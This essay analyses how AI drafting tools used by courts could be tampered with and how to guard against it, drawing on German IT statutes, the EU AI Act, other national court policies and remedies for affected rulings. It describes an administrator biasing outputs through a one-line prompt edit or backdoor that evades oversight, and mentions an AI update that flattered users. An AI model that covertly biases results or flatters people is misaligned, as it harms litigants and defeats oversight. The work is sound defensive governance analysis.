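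A judge who starts from the software's draft is not independent of the software. Rivest's definition excludes a related problem in voting, that a machine could steer people by showing one candidate's name slightly brighter, because there is no correct result to protect until the voter has chosen. In a court that uses AI drafts, this kind of steering is the main danger. If the draft persuades the judge to accept the wrong result, the signature accurately records a choice that the software influenced, so it cannot serve as the court's equivalent of a paper ballot.

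A short decision that the judge records before opening the draft would be much better. It might be two lines naming the winner and the amount. The court would enter it in the log, then let the judge see the draft and explain any change of mind. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments. The first tested this order of work with 150 laypeople in Spain, who judged defendants' guilt with the help of a faulty AI. Across both experiments, wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment.

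Some judges already decide a case before using AI to draft the ruling. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes does this (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a Shenzhen court where judges decide first, the model writes reasons for the decision, and the judges revise them. Liu and Li warn that this can reinforce a judge's initial mistake, because the model supplies arguments for whatever the judge already believes. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence on whether this happens. A court worried about tampering could reduce the risk by having the model draft its ruling without seeing the judge's decision, so that a disagreement prompts the judge to look again.

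Deciding before seeing the software's draft takes time, because the judge has to read the file before the software can save any work. A court that can't do this in every case could require it in a tenth of them, chosen at random after the drafts are logged. The judge would have to work from the original documents, because an AI summary could steer the decision as easily as a draft.

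## Legal rules on who may control a court's computers

Judges in the German state of Hesse sued because an agency of the state's finance administration operated the network on which they wrote their rulings. They argued that this violated the independence that the German constitution guarantees them. *Entwurf eines IT-Gesetzes für die Justiz des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2015), a bill that another German state drew up in response, describes the case in detail.

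Hesse's service court of appeal, which hears disputes between judges and the state that employs them, ruled on 20 April 2010 that outside administration of the courts' computer network does not in itself violate judicial independence. The state did not have to give the courts a separate network or separate administrators. But the court allowed central operation only on two conditions. Binding rules must govern how documents from a judge's decision-making are handled, and the justice minister must check compliance jointly with elected representatives of the judges, who have an equal say. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling on 6 October 2011, and the Federal Constitutional Court left it in place on 17 January 2013.

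The judges lost the argument about who should run the network, but they gained something more useful from the second condition, which a minister cannot meet by declaring that the ministry's own staff behaved well. In December 2011 Hesse passed a law that created an IT office for the justice system and put the finance agency's work for the courts under the justice ministry's supervision. The law also set up a control commission of elected judges, prosecutors and *Rechtspfleger*, senior court officers who can decide some matters themselves.

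### Schleswig-Holstein's statute

Schleswig-Holstein's courts rely on Dataport, a public IT provider that six German states own jointly. The state can check whether Dataport obeys the law but cannot direct its daily work, so the government decided to put the Hessian conditions into a statute. The parliamentary committee recommended the 2015 bill without changes (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Bericht und Beschlussempfehlung des Innen- und Rechtsausschusses*, 2016). Parliament passed it on 11 March 2016 in a single vote on a list of uncontroversial items (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Beschlussprotokoll über die 41. Tagung des Landtages*, 2016). Members voted on the original text, so the law matches the bill word for word, and only the Pirate Party opposed it (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Sammeldrucksache über Vorlagen gemäß § 63 Abs. 1a der Geschäftsordnung*, 2016). Parliament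 last amended the law in May 2018, and a bill on digital administration would leave it unchanged (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung*, 2026).

The 2016 text goes further than the Hessian court required, because it separates the courts' systems technically from those of the rest of the government. The operators must designate who holds administrator access. Administrators may not read or pass on to anyone, least of all to the ministries, documents that judges, prosecutors or *Rechtspfleger* write in their work. The ban also covers information about the documents, such as when a judge created one, and logs of how a judge uses the computer. It allows exceptions for the lawful supervision of judges and for access that is indispensable to keep the system running.

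The operator must log every access and report it immediately to the justice ministry. If the administrator opened a document that belongs to an identifiable person, the ministry must promptly tell that person directly. This rule is strong compared with Fujitsu's "unrestricted and unaudited" access to Horizon. Its weakness is that the operator informs the ministry first, so a minister who had ordered an improper search would also be responsible for telling the judge whose document was opened.

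The law's control commission has seven members: a judge from each of the five branches of the court system, a prosecutor and a *Rechtspfleger*. Staff councils, not the minister, appoint them. Members can enter the operators' premises, demand any information and open documents without telling the people concerned. If they find a breach, they set a deadline for correcting it. If the breach is serious or continues, they issue a formal objection and inform the operator's supervisor or contract partner. They cannot switch a system off or block an update.

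The government expected the commission's office to need up to half a full-time post. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Richterverband's *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Innen- und Rechtsausschusses am 10.02.2016* (2016), a submission from the state's association of judges and prosecutors, described the commission's role as key and urged the state to staff the commission as well as possible. The concern was reasonable because the members would struggle to find an altered kernel, even though they get up to 20 working days of training per term and can consult the state's data protection authority.

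Bavaria has a similar arrangement. A computing centre of the state tax office and private companies process its courts' data, and a council that includes judges acts as a check. The Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz requires a list naming each person who holds an administrator account and the tasks the account is for. The council receives this list at least every six months, or whenever it asks. Such a list takes almost no effort to produce, and it would have answered the question that the Post Office's solicitor was still asking Fujitsu weeks before the Horizon trial.

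### Reading a draft and changing one

The German rules grew out of a fear of surveillance, and their most detailed clauses protect confidentiality. An administrator of the small-claims system could add the sentence that tells the model to give more weight to business records without opening any judge's document, passing anything on or looking at anyone's log. The duty to report access would probably not apply, and no judge would receive a message, although the change could affect up to 3,000 rulings a year.

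Some parts of Schleswig-Holstein's law are relevant to altered software. The operators have a general duty to protect judicial independence. The ministry must hear the commission before it decides which standard software the courts use or orders specialised court software from Dataport, and the commission must get early notice of significant changes to the standard software. But the ministry can proceed even if the commission objects, and someone making a one-sentence edit would be unlikely to consider it significant.

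The constitution may offer more protection than the statute. Berlit (2012), in *Richterliche Unabhängigkeit und elektronische Akte*, explains that German courts distinguish a core of judicial work, which nobody may interfere with, from an outer area of equipment and organisation that the administration may arrange. A measure in the outer area still violates independence if it is intended or likely to influence a judge's decision, even indirectly. Berlit adds that an unintended effect can be enough. A drafting tool that favours one side should therefore fail this test, even if nobody intended the bias. But Berlit also warns that much badly organised court technology does not violate judicial independence, so judges would need evidence that the tool influenced decisions, which confidentiality rules don't give them.

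A modest amendment would help by treating a change to a prompt, search setting or model like an administrator's access to a judge's document. The operator would log the change and notify every judge who uses the tool when it notifies the ministry. In the small-claims court, each change would require one message to about a hundred people.

Outsiders can expect to learn less than judges. In an August 2026 reply on Transparenzportal Schleswig-Holstein (2026) about access to electronic court files, officials pointed to the IT law for the courts and declined to answer where disclosure would harm overriding interests of public security. Some secrecy is justified because details of the administrators' access would help an intruder. The commission's right to see everything matters more because the public cannot check for itself.

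### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products that must meet certain standards. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The small-claims system clearly falls into this class, but a program that anonymises judgments does not. The supplier of a summarising tool could argue that the tool is also outside the class because it only prepares material for the judge and poses no significant risk. Poland's SLPS is probably not an AI system under the Act, because it carries out rules that people wrote and infers nothing from data, although the Warsaw court cited the Act in case C-159/25.

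These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to courts, and the second to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The Act as originally passed also set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems used by public authorities, so a court that installs a tool early may have longer to comply.

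Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. The supplier and the court must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but tampering can go unnoticed for longer than that. SolarWinds' customers ran the backdoor in Orion for about nine months before anyone found it, and a tenant who becomes suspicious a year after losing a case could find that the relevant entries have been deleted. The Act also leaves the logs with the people who run the system, so a court that wants protection from its operator needs to send copies elsewhere.

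The rules on human oversight require systems to be designed so that the person in charge can understand their limits, resist the habit of relying on them and override their output. A judge who edits and signs drafts could meet these requirements and still miss 20 rigged rulings a year.

The cybersecurity rules come closest to addressing tampering. Suppliers must protect a system's outputs against attempts to alter them and, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and models. However, the general duty refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". This raises the same difficulty as the Court of Justice's wording on SLPS, because a supplier's own developer is not a third party.

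Before a high-risk system goes into use, its supplier must assess whether it meets these requirements. For court systems, no outside body takes part in the assessment, and a ministry that builds its own tool counts as the supplier. Once a system is in use, the Act requires each member state to have it supervised by the data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which must not interfere with judges' decisions. Having a regulator outside the ministry is better than the usual arrangement, in which the operator answers only to itself, but the regulator will mostly read documents that the supplier wrote.

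### Which updates are substantial

A supplier must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change in purpose is easy to recognise. The supplier would have to assess the small-claims court's tool again if the court started using it for family cases, a use that the Los Angeles contract envisages for Learned Hand's tool.

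Compliance is harder to judge, because finding out whether the change affects it requires testing the new version, and the supplier decides how much to test. The sentence about business records does not change the tool's purpose. It would change results only in nearly balanced cases, where either outcome looks defensible, so the tool's measured accuracy might stay the same. A supplier could honestly conclude that the change was minor.

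The Act's introductory notes give a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and call for a new assessment. It is unclear whether this includes a monthly security patch or a new graphics driver. If it does, a court would have to reassess its system every few weeks, which would discourage patching. But if the example covers only a move from one operating system to another, it would not cover a driver update that changes the rounding in every draft.

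The rules leave another gap for planned changes. A supplier that describes future updates in its first assessment can make them without a new assessment, much as American regulators approve some changes to medical AI in advance. This suits an update for the late-fee cap, because lawyers can write down which results should change. But a description such as "regular retraining on recent rulings" is so broad that it could cover almost any biased update.

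Under the rule, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system legally becomes its supplier and takes on all of a supplier's duties. A court that fine-tunes a model on its own judgments could therefore become responsible for the technical documentation, even though a company built the system.

A secret backdoor would almost always count as a substantial change, but the person who installs one will not ask for an assessment, so the rule is more useful against careless suppliers than dishonest ones. A court can make the rule stricter by contract. For instance, it can require a new assessment of any change to the prompt, the search or the weights, and of any other update that shifts results in one direction when the court reruns its 1,000 old cases.

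### Court policies in Brazil, India and California

Many courts have also adopted their own AI policies. Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025, from the National Council of Justice, sorts tools by risk, requires courts to register them on a national platform and creates a national committee to oversee the scheme. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued a policy for the state's lower courts. It allows only approved AI tools and forbids judges and staff from using AI to reach any finding or judgment. California's rule 10.430, also from 2025, requires every court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The rule binds court staff, but only an advisory companion standard covers judges deciding cases.

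For a litigant worried about tampering, the important matters are who must approve a change, who holds the logs and who gets told.

| Rules | Who approves a change | Who holds the logs | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein's IT law | The ministry, after hearing the commission on major choices | Not specified; the ministry gets a report of each access | The author of a document that an administrator opened |
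| EU AI Act | The supplier, with a new assessment if the change is substantial | The supplier and the court, each for the logs it controls | People affected, that AI is in use; the regulator, after a serious incident |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Mainly the court that runs the tool, under national oversight | The court, whose system records each use of generative AI in drafting | Readers of the ruling, if the judge chooses to mention it |
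| Kerala's policy | The High Court or India's Supreme Court approves tools | Each court, which records the tool and how a person checked its output | The High Court's IT department, when a user reports an error |
| California's rule 10.430 | Not specified | Not specified | The public, if a work that staff release consists entirely of AI output |

Brazil's automatic record is the most useful of these provisions. If investigators discovered that STJ Logos had run in altered form for three weeks, the court could at least list the rulings that the tool had helped to draft in that period. The record would be better if it included the hash of the software release. Kerala's duty to report errors is also sensible, because it collects scattered complaints in one place.

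Kerala's approval applies to a tool, and a hosted tool can change while keeping its name. California's disclosure rule has a similar gap, because it covers only material that consists entirely of AI output, which excludes a draft that an attorney has edited. None of the five sets of rules clearly requires anyone to tell a losing party that the software changed the week before their case.

### Sharp's warning and the case for central operation

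Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence* reports a speech by Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge who headed the King's Bench Division until her planned retirement in October 2026. She warned of "system capture", in which courts could come to depend on a few commercial systems, "updated invisibly and controlled externally", without anyone committing a crime. She said a model that the government buys may, "without impropriety, reflect executive priorities", and one built for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing. She expected standard prompts and summaries to lead gradually to standard outcomes.

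The reported remarks include no example of this happening to a court. But OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows how it could happen without anyone breaking a rule. A law against unauthorised access would not cover such an update. Sharp's definition of independence is broader than such a law, since it includes freedom from hidden dependencies that shape an answer before the judge has fully reasoned towards it.

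Courts should not necessarily run all their own IT. In August 2013, Schleswig-Holstein's government rejected the idea of an IT service owned by the courts because the state was cutting jobs and could not fund enough qualified staff. The state would also have lost the savings from sharing Dataport's facilities, which the bill describes as meeting the federal standard for data that need a high level of protection. According to Süptitz and Eymann, the federal administration has also set out to concentrate its IT operations in a few providers, which could affect the federal courts.

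Staffing is a strong argument for using a central provider. Keeping one administrator on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, and having a second available to approve each change brings the total to about ten. That is too expensive for a small court but affordable for a provider serving fifty. Large suppliers also find flaws sooner and can send a patch to every customer on the same day, although CrowdStrike's faulty file reached its customers just as quickly. The Kammergericht in Berlin was running its own IT when malware crippled its systems in 2019, and the city then decided to move them to its central provider.

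Central operation does not guarantee good service, however. In *Offener Brief zur E-Akte Hessen* (2026), the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, a German judges' association, complains that the electronic filing and case-file systems fail completely more and more often in Hesse, the state where the litigation began. It argues that an unstable case file impairs the core of judicial work. Judges in Hesse work in the evenings and at weekends but have no IT support at those times, even though their elected representatives have sat on a control commission for more than a decade.

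The Hessian courts were probably right that supervision matters more than ownership. A court-owned data centre with one overworked administrator would be easier to tamper with than Dataport, and the court president could still give that administrator orders. The sensible division is to let a central or commercial provider run and patch the machines, while people whom the ministry cannot appoint or dismiss hold the logs and some of the keys needed to release updates. Schleswig-Holstein's existing commission could take on this role if it had a technician and the power to delay changes that affect what judges read.

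### Punishing the person who altered the system

Most countries punish people who interfere with computers, but many of the offences require that the person acted without authority, which is hard to prove when the suspect had the password. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant did not break the main federal law on computer crime when he searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database and only his purpose was improper. An administrator who sells a landlord advance notice of draft rulings could raise the same defence, though a prosecutor could still charge bribery.

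Changing or destroying data is a different offence under the same law. Michael Thomas, an IT manager, deleted hundreds of his employer's files and disabled its backups before resigning, then argued that deleting files had been part of his job. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 because his employer had not authorised him to do damage. A prosecutor could use this reasoning against an administrator who alters a filter on precedents, but would have to prove that the change was malicious and not a clumsy repair.

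Under Brazil's penal code, an authorised official who enters false data in a public database, or improperly alters correct data, for gain or to cause harm faces two to twelve years in prison. A separate offence, with a penalty of three months to two years, covers officials who modify a public information system or program without the authorisation or request of a competent authority. A technician who biases a drafting tool on a minister's instructions could therefore claim to have been authorised. Courts might answer that no authority is competent to order such a change, but it would be better for the law to say so expressly.

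The difference in penalties also makes little sense for judicial AI. An official who enters one false warrant could get twelve years in prison, while one who changes the program and affects 2,000 rulings faces at most two, unless prosecutors find another offence. Legislators wrote these provisions in 2000, when programs stored decisions made by people.

### Rulings that an altered system has already produced

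Convicting the administrator does not overturn the ruling against the tenant. A ruling that a judge signed normally remains valid until a court sets it aside, even if someone tampered with the draft. The tenant can ask a higher court to look at the case afresh if the time for an appeal has not expired, but people usually discover tampering after that.

German civil procedure allows a party to reopen a final judgment on limited grounds, including that it rests on a forged document, that the opposing party obtained it by a crime, or that a judge committed a criminal breach of duty in the case. These grounds normally require a criminal conviction first. An altered entry in the court file might count as a forged document. An altered draft fits these grounds poorly, because it is not evidence, and an administrator acting alone is neither the opposing party nor a judge. A party has a stronger basis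 for challenging a rigged choice of judge, since an improperly composed court is a separate ground. In most cases the right to reopen ends five years after the judgment becomes final, regardless of what is discovered later.

US federal courts are more flexible. A party has one year to complain of fraud by an opponent, but no fixed limit applies to "fraud on the court", meaning corruption of the judicial process. Judges interpret this narrowly and usually look for misconduct by a judge or lawyer. Secretly altering the court's drafting tool ought to qualify, though no court appears to have decided this.

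Even with a right to reopen the case, the tenant has to connect the tampering to a particular ruling. Massachusetts faced a comparable problem after a chemist at a state drug laboratory admitted falsifying tests. Nobody could work out which of the chemist's many thousands of results were false. In 2014 the state's highest court decided that defendants whose samples the chemist had signed for did not have to prove misconduct in their own case. They still had to show that knowing about the misconduct would probably have changed their decision to plead guilty. Reviewing the cases one by one proved far too slow, and in April 2017 prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 of them at once under a procedure the court had ordered. Britain's Parliament went further and quashed most of the Horizon convictions by statute.

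Dismissal works for criminal charges because the state can give up its own case. In a tenancy dispute, cancelling the ruling takes a win away from a landlord who may have deserved it. The small-claims court would have to decide the cases again, and the amount of work would depend on its records. If the court can tell from its log that an altered release ran for three weeks, it would have to redo the cases behind about 12,000 drafts. A hundred judges each closing 8.6 cases a day could do this in 14 working days if they did nothing else. If the court kept no record of versions and knows only that someone altered the tool at some point in the year, it would have to reconsider 200,000 rulings, which would take all hundred judges a full year.

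The court should contact the parties itself, since most of them do not know which software drafted their ruling. It should also presume, as the Massachusetts court did, that a draft from the altered release was unsafe. The losing party can then get a new decision without proving how the tampering affected the old one. The judge who makes the new decision should not see the original draft.

A new decision cannot always put the parties back where they were. A landlord can repay a deposit, but a tenant who was wrongly evicted will often find another family living in the flat. Compensation would then have to come from the state or the supplier. German law protects the state from claims over a judge's wrong judgment unless the judge committed a crime. A tenant could argue that this protection exists for judges and does not cover a ministry whose administrator altered the tool, but would need the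 ministry's logs to prove the alteration.
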